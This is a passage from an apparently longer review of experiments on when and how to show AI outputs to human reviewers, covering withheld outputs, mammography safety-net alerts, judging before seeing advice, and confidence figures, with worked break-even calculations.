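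### Radiologists and uncertain scores

Two of the same economists had earlier studied professionals and found a stronger case for withholding the output. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first a working paper in 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the AI's disease probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five highly experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

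The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average. The probabilities improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologist was unsure and did harm when the radiologist was confident. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' diagnoses.

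Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to radiologists failing to notice that the AI's prediction is based on the same image they are looking at. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray puts the odds of pneumonia at 2 to 1, and the patient's history cuts those odds to a third. A radiologist who combines the two correctly gets odds of 2 × 1/3, or a 40% chance of pneumonia. The AI uses only the shadow and reports 67%. If she treats that as new evidence, she counts the shadow twice, and her odds become 2 × 2 × 1/3, or 57%, which changes her answer from a correct "no" to a wrong "yes". Simply ignoring the AI can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who ignored it would do as well as she did alone.

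This may explain why withholding the output helped the radiologists but not the fact-checkers. GPT-4o answered from memory while the fact-checkers searched the web, and its judgements were only weakly correlated with theirs. The fact-checkers were therefore nearly right if they treated GPT-4o's score as independent evidence.

The two groups also underused the AI for different reasons. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight for independent evidence, the radiologists gave the AI a weight of about 0.26 and their own reading 0.87. The fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and their own judgment 1.6. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. Two experiments with different tasks can't establish this explanation.

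The researchers calculated that the best arrangement would send most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see its output. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's output with their own judgment, far more X-rays would go to radiologists with AI help, so better training could weaken the case for withholding the output.

### Predicting where help will help

An AI's uncertainty is only a rough guide to whether its output will help a person. A direct approach is to predict the benefit itself. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, call this benefit the value of information:

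value of information = error rate without the output − error rate with it

Suppose a company wants to help its staff spot fraudulent emails, which come in three equally common kinds.

| Kind of email | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoices | 30% | 18% | +12 points |
| Genuine newsletters | 10% | 14% | −4 points |
| Fake messages from colleagues | 45% | 42% | +3 points |

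If the company can show the output on only a third of emails, it should choose the fake invoices. With no limit, it should also show the output on the fake messages from colleagues, but still hide it on newsletters. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy always starts with the cases with the highest value and continues until it reaches the limit or the value falls to zero. A rule that prioritized the hardest emails would start with the messages from colleagues, where people make the most mistakes but the AI hardly helps.

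In practice the company would not know these figures. Nobody can judge the same email for the first time both with and without help, so Giacchetta and colleagues use answers from two groups of people, one with help and one without. They train one model to predict errors with help and another to predict errors without it, then subtract one prediction from the other. The groups have to resemble each other and the people who will later use the system. If the predictions are poor enough, the policy can do worse than never showing the output.

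The researchers first tested the method on answers from earlier experiments. On emails, people were right about 79% of the time without AI and 76% when they always saw its verdict. Accuracy was about 81% when the verdict was shown on up to 30% of emails, chosen by the predicted value of showing it. On noisy photographs, always showing the AI's suggestions raised accuracy from 77% to 85%, and selective display reached 86%. The test sets contained only 200 emails and 241 photographs, so selective display gained only a handful of correct answers over the better of always or never showing the output.

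A rule based on the AI's uncertainty did worse. On emails, it never beat letting people judge without the AI, because it showed verdicts on difficult cases whether or not those verdicts helped.

### Help that nobody asked for

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two new studies, with 273 people classifying photographs and 272 classifying emails. Each person judged 20 items. Half the participants could ask for the AI output on up to 6 or 14 items. The others saw it on the items selected by the researchers' rule. The output was a verdict for emails and a list of one or more possible labels for photographs.

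| | Photographs, on request | Photographs, chosen by rule | Emails, on request | Emails, chosen by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| Followed the AI when they saw its output | 93% | 91% | 96% | 85% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 2.90 | 3.06 | 3.32 | 3.04 |

The rule improved accuracy on photographs but not on emails. Part of the improvement may have come from giving people more help, not from choosing better items. People who could ask for help on 14 photographs asked for it on six on average, while people under the rule received it on all 14. The researchers discouraged requests by telling participants that a tie for a bonus would go to whoever had asked for less help. They also had no group that received help on randomly chosen items.

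On emails, people followed the AI's verdict 96% of the time when they had asked for it, but 85% of the time when it appeared without their asking. Giacchetta and colleagues calculate that the second group would have scored 85% instead of 82% if they had accepted every verdict they saw. The researchers cite psychological research in which people valued outcomes more when they had chosen them.

A simpler explanation is that people ask for help when they are unsure, and unsure people are easier to persuade. The researchers compared the same set of emails in both groups, but the people who asked about a given email were probably the ones who were unsure about it. Resistance may also have some benefit, since people who had not asked for the verdict appeared to do better in the rare cases where it was wrong, although there were too few of these cases to be confident.

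The rule itself was probably weaker on emails. With the lower limit, help had improved accuracy in the earlier data for 25% of the photographs the rule selected and 7% of the others. For emails the figures were 40% and 30%, so the rule did only a little better than choosing at random. Even perfectly obedient participants would have gained little from its choice of emails.

### An alert after a normal reading

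An organisation can better tell where a reviewer needs help if it first gets the reviewer's own judgement. Giacchetta and colleagues describe an experiment by Gali Noti and Yiling Chen in which people estimated the risk in pretrial cases, then saw an algorithm's score only when a model predicted that the score would be more accurate than their estimate. These people made better predictions than those who always saw the score.

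The largest test of conditional display in medicine is PRAIM, a German breast screening study. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, as is usual in Germany. They could choose whether to use Vara's AI-supported viewing software.

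The software tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist before anyone reads them. For the most suspicious ones, it has a "safety net". The radiologist first reads these examinations without an alert, and one appears only if she calls an examination unsuspicious. The alert marks the worrying area and prompts her to reconsider, and she can accept or reject the suggestion.

At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 women. The safety net worked as follows in that group:

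| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI result suspicious enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Alert shown to a radiologist | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists saw an alert on fewer than 1% of examinations and accepted about half of the alerts, so they were not accepting them automatically. Among women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 14% of all women recalled in the AI group. The 204 cancers found this way were 12% of those found in the group, although the second radiologist might have caught some anyway. The study counts cancers found at screening, so it can't show how many rejected alerts were right.

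With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. They recalled about the same number of women. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

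The safety net may not explain the whole difference. One extra cancer per 1,000 women would mean about 260 extra cancers in the AI group, more than the 204 found after radiologists accepted an alert, although the margin of error is wide. The "normal" tags may have given radiologists more time for difficult cases. The groups may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed, since radiologists chose when to use the software and tended to use it on easier examinations. Some of the researchers work for Vara. A randomised trial of the safety net alone would resolve much of this uncertainty.

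In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) also withheld the AI output until two radiologists had done the usual readings. The AI then acted as an additional reader and could send a case to further review. They estimate that this would find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women.

PRAIM also shows that human reading may add little when an AI rates an examination as very likely to be normal. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, and recalled 1,905 women to find them. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with seven in the AI group as a whole. Reading each of these examinations once, at the average of 39 seconds, would take about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations,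 detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Whether those benefits justify missing the 20 cancers is a question for patients and health services as well as statisticians.

### What reviewers infer from silence

A hidden output can still influence a reviewer who knows that the AI has assessed the item. She may be reassured when no output appears, as the readers studied by Taib and colleagues seem to have been.

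The PRAIM figures show how much a missing message can reveal. In the AI group, radiologists found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women overall. The rate was 0.13 per 1,000 among examinations tagged "normal" and 15.7 per 1,000 among those without the tag. A radiologist who opens an untagged examination therefore knows that cancer is more than twice as likely as average.

Such inferences can be useful if they are correct. Agarwal and colleagues consider a policy in which the AI approves every statement it scores above 0.58 and sends the rest to people without a score. People who know the rule will be more suspicious of the statements they receive. The researchers predict that this suspicion would raise people's accuracy on those statements to 65.3%, compared with 61.2% if they judged them mixed in with all the others. In the experiments on routing without scores, participants saw the share of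 true statements among those they received, so they did not have to guess what a missing score meant.

Giacchetta and colleagues used a more questionable message. When the rule withheld help, participants read that the AI had determined assistance was "not required". But the rule also withheld help because of the limit on how often help could appear. With the lower limit, help had improved accuracy in the earlier data for about 30% of the emails where the rule withheld it. Participants could reasonably have taken the message to mean that the email was easy. A neutral statement that no output is available for this item would be more accurate, and reviewers could also be told how the rule works.

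A policy that depends on reviewers not understanding it may stop working as they learn. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of exaggerating the AI's scores to make up for people's reluctance to follow them. If people took the exaggerated scores at face value, accuracy would be 74.7%. Once they learned what the scores meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the accuracy predicted for showing unaltered scores.

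The safety net avoids part of this problem because the radiologist reads the examination before she knows whether an alert will appear. If none appears, she can infer that the AI did not strongly disagree, but by then she has made her judgement. She may still read less carefully because she knows the safety net is there, though PRAIM did not measure this.

### Responsibility for what stays hidden

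Withholding the AI output can leave a reviewer responsible for a decision she made without information her employer had. In PRAIM, the software analysed every woman's mammogram, but the radiologists reading the comparison group's mammograms did not see the results. In that group, 3,140 women had an AI result suspicious enough to trigger an alert. Radiologists probably noticed many of these cases themselves, but a woman whose cancer they missed could fairly ask why nobody had looked at the AI result that flagged it.

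Sending such cases to the AI alone would not solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues note that full automation faces considerable legal and regulatory obstacles in medicine, and that the AI tools American regulators approve for clinical decisions usually assist a person. If a person must decide every case, the fact-checking results support showing every score, while the radiology results support hiding the uncertain ones. An organisation would need evidence from its own reviewers before hiding any output.

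Showing outputs only on some cases is easier to defend than withholding them permanently, because the reviewer eventually sees the outputs that most strongly contradict her judgement. It also leaves a record of her first judgement, the alert and her response. An organisation that withholds outputs entirely could keep a similar record, with the reason for each omission, and have someone check a random sample. In that case, the people who wrote the rule for withholding outputs should answer for its mistakes, since the reviewer had no chance to correct them.

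Any rule based on a cut-off also needs regular checks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial installation of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service. The live data differed enough from the earlier test data that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold. A similar change could cause a rule for hiding outputs to start withholding useful ones, and reviewers would be unlikely to notice because they would never see the hidden outputs.

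## Does judging first make the final decision more accurate?

Asking reviewers to judge first should help on items the AI gets wrong, but may hurt on items it gets right, because people defend answers they have already given. The break-even reasoning used earlier for showing an output also works for this choice. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong. Suppose that, compared with immediate display, judging first raises accuracy by g points when the output is wrong and lowers it by c points when the output is right. Judging first then improves overall accuracy if

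e × g > (1 − e) × c, or e > c / (c + g)

If half the AI's outputs are wrong, reviewers must gain one percentage point of accuracy on the wrong outputs to offset each point they lose on the correct ones. They must gain three points if 25% of the outputs are wrong, and more than twelve if 7.5% are wrong.

On yes-or-no questions, if judging first only made people follow the AI less often, it would lower accuracy on right outputs by as many points as it raised accuracy on wrong ones. Overall accuracy would then rise only if the AI were wrong more than half the time. To improve accuracy with an AI that is usually right, judging first has to make people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Changes to a display often fail to do this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right 75% of the time, each one-point rise in the share of right advice that participants accepted came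 with a 0.88-point fall in the share of wrong advice they rejected. Those displays differed in content, but the same test applies to whether people judge before or after seeing the AI's output.

### Radiologists who kept their first answers

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars, who marked which of 33 findings appeared in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's flags and confidence figures together with the image. The other eight completed their answers for each image before seeing the AI's output, and could then revise them. The answer key was the majority view of 10 to 13 expert radiologists, and the AI matched it on 94% of findings.

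Radiologists who saw the AI output immediately were right on 91% of findings and those who judged first on 90%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. These percentages are not very informative, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%.

The split by AI accuracy is more useful. On findings where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, the results were:

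| | Output shown at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Here c is 2 and g is 4, so judging first would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. But the standard errors range from 1 to 4 points, so the true threshold is very uncertain.

The radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about one in twenty of those that conflicted with its output, so their 90% score is close to what they would have achieved without help. They may have changed so few partly because reopening a form with 33 completed answers is tedious. A reviewer with a single answer to reconsider might be more willing.

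Order also made less difference for findings that needed immediate care, where mistakes would be most serious. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists marked it present 67% of the time if they saw the AI's output immediately and 65% if they judged first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Judging first took no more time on average (about 190 seconds per image in both groups), but it seems to have made radiologists more confident. When they saw something that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% when the AI's output was shown immediately.

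### Suggestions that arrive during the work

Designers can also delay an output without asking for a first answer. In *Human-AI Collaboration for UX Evaluation* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2021), 24 usability evaluators watched recordings of people struggling with a museum website and a coffee machine, and noted each problem. For one video, all the AI's suggested problems appeared on a timeline at the start. For the other, each suggestion appeared only when the video reached that moment. Half the evaluators also saw an explanation of each suggestion.

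The researchers simulated the AI. They took a list of 28 real problems, removed four at random, and added five false ones, so 24 of the 29 suggestions (83%) were right.

| | No explanation, all at start | No explanation, during video | Explanation, all at start | Explanation, during video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems found | 45% | 59% | 56% | 48% |
| Right suggestions accepted | 53% | 62% | 55% | 61% |
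| False suggestions accepted | 3% | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| Problems the AI missed, found anyway | 12% | 21% | 23% | 12% |

Without explanations, evaluators found more real problems when the suggestions arrived during the video, but they also accepted more false ones. They also took longer, spending 2.8 minutes per minute of video compared with 2.2. With explanations, timing made no clear difference.

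This is some evidence against the idea that later display protects people from wrong outputs, since here it seems to have made them rely more on the AI's suggestions, both good and bad. The evidence is weak, though, because evaluators had only about 30 chances in each column to accept a false suggestion, so the 3% represents roughly one acceptance. Evaluators could also see each suggestion before forming a view of that moment in the video, so the experiment can't show how recording a judgement first would have affected their decisions.

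### Physicians with a language model

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after working out their own answers. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Graders scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

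Physicians who judged first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be chance, because the plausible range runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 8 points against it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (plausible range 1.1 to 16). That was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than a result the trial set out to test.

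Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians revised their answers. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the judge-first cases and fell in 12. A conversation with a language model that comments on both sets of answers may be harder to ignore than a row of flags.

The order also affected the AI. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it apparently did not. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. So although judging first protected the physicians' independence, it compromised the AI's, which makes the trial's comparison of the two orders less fair to judging first than it looks. An organisation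 can avoid this by running the AI before the reviewer answers, or by never giving it the reviewer's answer. Otherwise, the AI's second opinion may partly repeat the reviewer's.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports the opposite ranking. Physicians who made an initial diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice were the most accurate, followed by those who saw the advice together with the clinical information, and then those who had no AI advice. The researchers asked the physicians to think aloud. Those who judged first reviewed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more actively with the AI's reasons. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

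Judging first needs to produce exactly this improvement. But thinking aloud may have contributed to it, because physicians who have to explain themselves can't easily skim past the AI's reasons. Everett and colleagues did not separate physicians' scores by whether the AI was right, so their trial can't show whether the physicians improved in the same way.

### Advice on request, or only on disagreement

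*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people recruited online in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI verdicts came from a real face recognition model and were right for 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically on half the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the rest. They asked for it 27% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the AI was right, having to ask lowered the odds of a correct answer by 13%, which was barely statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, having to ask raised the odds by about 40%, but this could be chance. This is the expected trade-off of less over-reliance for more under-reliance.

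In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict, and the AI's similarity score for the two faces appeared either automatically or on request. Accuracy again did not differ overall. People asked for the score on 13% of pairs, and when the verdict was right, they did worse on those pairs than on the others. Apparently they asked when they doubted the verdict, and a percentage alone did not reassure them.

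Only the third experiment required a first answer. Its 86 participants judged 40 pairs with no AI, 40 with the verdict on screen from the start, and 40 where they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The shares of errors that Kokje and colleagues report give these accuracies:

| | Verdict shown at once | Judged first, verdict shown on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 92.3% | 93.2% |
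| AI right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| AI wrong | 71.7% | 62.4% |

Reviewers were more accurate with either display than with no AI, and the overall difference between the two displays could be due to chance. But judging first made reviewers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, contrary to the usual pattern.

The participants' first answers suggest why. On pairs the AI got wrong, 74% of first answers were right, only slightly better than the answers of people who saw the verdict at once. Accuracy then fell when participants saw a verdict that contradicted their answer. Because there were only two possible answers, a wrong verdict could contradict only people who were right, and about one in six of them switched to the wrong answer. The other 26% of first answers made the same mistake as the AI. Those participants saw no verdict, so nothing prompted them to look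 again.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In the third experiment, participants accepted a wrong verdict shown by the AI in 2.1% of all decisions with immediate display and 0.9% with conditional display. This count excludes cases where their first answer already matched the AI's mistake. Including those cases raises the conditional figure to 2.8%, above the figure for immediate display. Under-reliance fell from 5.6% to 4.0%.

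The AI was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs, three in each block. Something unusual about those nine pairs could have produced the reversal, although the difference was statistically significant.

### The break-even point for student teachers

The clearest evidence for judging first comes from an experiment with 240 student teachers at a Chinese university, reported in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's. One scenario described a student who rarely volunteered in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that silence showed disengagement. The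 experts did not consider silence alone to be evidence of disengagement.

GPT-4 drafted the recommendations, and Yan revised them so that six of the 12 contained a deliberate but plausible error. One group (72 people in the main analysis) answered before seeing each recommendation and then gave a final answer. Another group (76 people) saw the recommendation before answering, and later received a prompt to reread the scenario and reconsider. A third group (70 people) had no AI.

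| | Judged first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, when the recommendation was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct, when the recommendation was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the wrong recommendation in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the recommendation was wrong, judging first multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.91 (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). The judge-first group did about as well on these scenarios as people with no AI, so judging first prevented most of the harm from wrong recommendations. When the recommendation was right, the odds ratio was 0.82 (0.60 to 1.13), so Yan could not detect a difference.

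From the raw percentages, g is 16.2 points and c is 1.0, which gives a break-even error rate of

1.0 / (1.0 + 16.2) ≈ 6%

On this reckoning, judging first would pay with almost any AI that makes more than the occasional mistake. But the odds ratios, which take account of the student teachers' scores on six earlier scenarios, imply a larger cost. Applied to the 66.2% and 37.3% in the table, they turn c into about 4.5 points and g into about 15.9, and the break-even rate rises to

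4.5 / (4.5 + 15.9) ≈ 22%

The break-even error rate of 22% is close to the one-fifth implied by the cognitive forcing experiment of Buçinca and colleagues, but it is uncertain. If the true odds ratio for right recommendations were at the bottom of its interval, judging first would lower accuracy by about 12 points when the AI is right, and would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than roughly 43% of the time. If the ratio were at the top of the interval, judging first would not reduce accuracy when the AI is right, and would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI made any mistakes.

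The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether judging first makes final decisions more accurate with most AI systems anyone would want to use. It found "no detectable difference" when the AI was right, but judging first could still reduce accuracy in those cases by an amount too small to detect with 148 people. Because those cases make up nearly all the items, even a small loss of accuracy on them could outweigh the benefit.

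### Why error rates change the verdict

Suppose the student teachers' behaviour stayed the same while the share of wrong recommendations changed. Judging first would then have these effects on overall accuracy:

| AI error rate | Using the raw percentages | Using the adjusted odds ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.1 points | −3.5 points |
| 7.5% | +0.3 points | −3.0 points |
| 20% | +2.4 points | −0.5 points |
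| 50% | +7.6 points | +5.7 points |

The measured benefit of judging first depends on how often the AI is wrong. A researcher who set half the AI's recommendations to be wrong would find a large benefit. Another, studying the same people with the face-matching AI's 7.5% error rate, would find no benefit or a small loss. Both results would be correct for the conditions tested, but the first would better estimate the effect when the AI is wrong, and the second would better estimate the effect in ordinary use.

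The calculation assumes that people behave the same way at every error rate, which is doubtful. A reviewer who often sees implausible advice may start checking all of it. If the AI is nearly always right, she may stop looking closely, and judging first could then protect her more than it protected the student teachers. But she may also start treating her first answer as a formality, and then judging first would protect her less.

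Error rates can't explain why the third face-matching experiment had the opposite result, with judging first making decisions less accurate when the AI was wrong. One likely reason is the display. Those participants saw the AI's verdict only when it contradicted the answer they had just given, whereas the student teachers saw a recommendation every time. The tasks also differ. A fluent recommendation can change how someone reads a classroom scenario, and judging first can protect against that. It is less likely to change how someone sees two faces side by side, and the participants' accuracy when the verdict was shown immediately suggests that wrong verdicts had not swayed them much.

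Scepticism towards AI advice can do as much harm as automation bias. A passport officer who ignores a correct warning lets through the same impostor as one who accepts a wrong reassurance. Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-risk work such as passport control and healthcare, where they consider scepticism preferable, but that preference doesn't hold in general. Judging first could also make decisions more accurate for impostors and less accurate for genuine travellers, or the reverse.

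### An experiment that could settle it

*Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) outlines a planned experiment that varies the timing of AI advice and warnings about its accuracy. An experiment to settle whether judging first makes professional reviewers' final decisions more accurate would need experts doing their usual work, an AI that makes its own mistakes at its usual rate, and enough of those mistakes to measure harm.

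A standard formula gives a rough idea of the size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two accuracy rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgements. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% on wrong outputs takes about 350 judgements per group. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers have to judge about 7,000 items to meet that many errors.

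A loss of accuracy on right outputs is harder to measure. Detecting a fall from 91% to 90% takes about 13,500 judgements per group. At a 5% error rate, an experiment of that size would include about 700 wrong outputs per group, twice as many as needed to measure the effect on wrong outputs. Researchers who add errors to save effort therefore reduce the work only for the easier measurement. They still have too few right outputs to tell whether judging first is harmless or lowers accuracy on almost all outputs by one percentage point.

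These totals are large but not unreasonable, because 100 reviewers in each group would have to judge about 142 items each. The number of judgements needed would actually be higher, because judgements by the same person or about the same item tend to be similar. Having each reviewer work in both orders on different items would offset some of this increase. The wrong outputs should also come from many different items, so that nine unusual cases can't determine the result.

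The experiment should include a group with no AI and test judge-first display separately from conditional display, since a verdict shown only when the AI disagrees with the reviewer may have a different effect from one that is always shown. Running it at two error rates, such as 5% and 25%, would show whether reviewers change their behaviour as the AI gets worse. If they don't, researchers could safely return to smaller experiments with added errors and correct the averages by arithmetic.

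## Do confidence and accuracy figures help reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones?

If reviewers could tell which outputs were wrong, the timing of the outputs would matter much less. Two kinds of figure might help them. Stated accuracy, such as "right on 88% of past sentences", is an average over many items. A confidence figure, such as 62%, should give the chance that one particular output is right.

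A reviewer can still use the AI's stated accuracy to decide how sure she needs to be before she overrules it, but she then has to sort the items by how sure she is of each one.

To help a reviewer, confidence figures have to be calibrated and vary from one output to the next. An AI that is right 70% of the time and shows "70%" beside every output is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't separate right outputs from wrong ones. If every figure is ten points too high, the figures still rank the outputs correctly, but a reviewer who is 75% sure of her own answer will replace it with an output marked "80%" that is actually 70% likely to be right.

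Early experiments mostly tested stated accuracy. In 2019 Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found that people's trust in a model depended on its stated and observed accuracy, and that the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated figure. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) discusses another experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which people tried to spot deception. Showing the AI's accuracy led people to accept more of its outputs, whether right or wrong. Their accuracy still improved, because the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

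A high stated accuracy doesn't always persuade people to follow an AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time scored only 49.8% after seeing its answers. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds that they would adopt a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. The experiment was small, with about 27 participants (inferred from its reported statistics).

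### Better trust without better decisions

Zhang and colleagues tested confidence figures with 72 people recruited online, who predicted from census profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice profiles, each person judged 40 more, answering first and then choosing between their own prediction and the AI's. Half the participants saw well-calibrated figures for how many times out of ten the AI was right on similar people.

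People who didn't see the figures chose the AI about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who did see them chose it more often when its confidence was above 80% and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. Their trust was therefore better calibrated, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

This is probably because the profiles that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people. People alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence, including the lowest. Warning people that the AI's confidence was low led them to rely on their own judgement, which was no more accurate than the AI's.

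Suppose half of an AI's outputs have a confidence of 90%, half have 55%, and both figures are accurate. Here are two reviewers who are equally good on the first half:

| | Alone, on the 90% items | Alone, on the 55% items | Always following the AI | Following whoever is better on each half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 80% | 50% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Second reviewer | 80% | 70% | 72.5% | 80% |

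The first reviewer should follow the AI on everything, so the confidence figures can't improve her decisions. The second should follow it on the 90% items and overrule it on the others. This makes her more accurate than she or the AI would be alone, because she knows something useful about the items on which the AI is unsure.

Zhang and colleagues tried to create this advantage by training a second AI without marital status, the most informative item in the profiles, and telling some participants that they had information the AI lacked. This made no clear difference to how often participants followed the AI. But the second AI was right on 83% of ordinary profiles, compared with 84% for the first, so the missing information made little difference to its accuracy. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checkers, who unlike the AI could search the web, did have an advantage when the AI's confidence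 was low.

### When 90% means 70%

Suppose an AI shows 90% confidence on 100 yes-or-no items but is right on only 70 of them. A reviewer working alone would be right on 80, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She knows her own accuracy is below the 90% shown, so she follows the AI whenever they disagree.

| Out of 100 items | What she expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| She and the AI disagree | 26 | 38 |
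| She is right and the AI is wrong | 8 | 24 |
| The AI is right and she is wrong | 18 | 14 |
| Correct if she keeps her own answers | 80 | 80 |
| Correct if she follows the AI | 90 | 70 |

Suppose an AI is labeled 90% accurate but is right only 70% of the time. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time and follows the AI expects to gain ten correct answers per 100 cases, but instead loses ten. The false figure harms reviewers whose own accuracy is between 70% and 90%, because it leads them to follow an AI that is less accurate than they are. Reviewers below 70% should follow the AI anyway, and those above 90% would ignore it anyway.

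The 38 disagreements are a sign that the figure is wrong, since she should have had only about 26, but few reviewers will keep count. Her employer can check more directly by finding the true answers for 50 items marked 90%. About 45 of the outputs will be right if the figure is accurate, and about 35 if the true rate is 70%, a difference large enough that chance would rarely hide it.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of misleading confidence figures. The study asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of participants, but its average confidence differed between them.

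| Average confidence shown | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice adopted | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Participants who noticed the figures were off | 29% | – | 26% |

When the confidence figure was ten points too high or too low, people lost roughly 40% of the benefit. Understating confidence did about as much harm as overstating it, so developers can't avoid the harm by lowering the figures. All three groups gave similar trust ratings, so a satisfaction survey would probably have missed the problem.

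In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. But they also lost trust in its predictions, which were still right 70% of the time. People with the overconfident AI accepted bad advice less often but rejected good advice more often, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

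Participants who saw the warning had to work out how much to discount each figure. If a developer knows that the figures are ten points too high, subtracting ten before showing them would be simpler.

### Cadets and radiologists

Training may affect how people respond to information about a system's quality. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

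The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained for the task, and others as still in testing. They call this high and low confidence, but the descriptions are closer to stated accuracy because they apply to the adviser as a whole rather than to its advice on a particular aircraft. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from a well-tested adviser as after advice from one still in testing. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often for both kinds of adviser.

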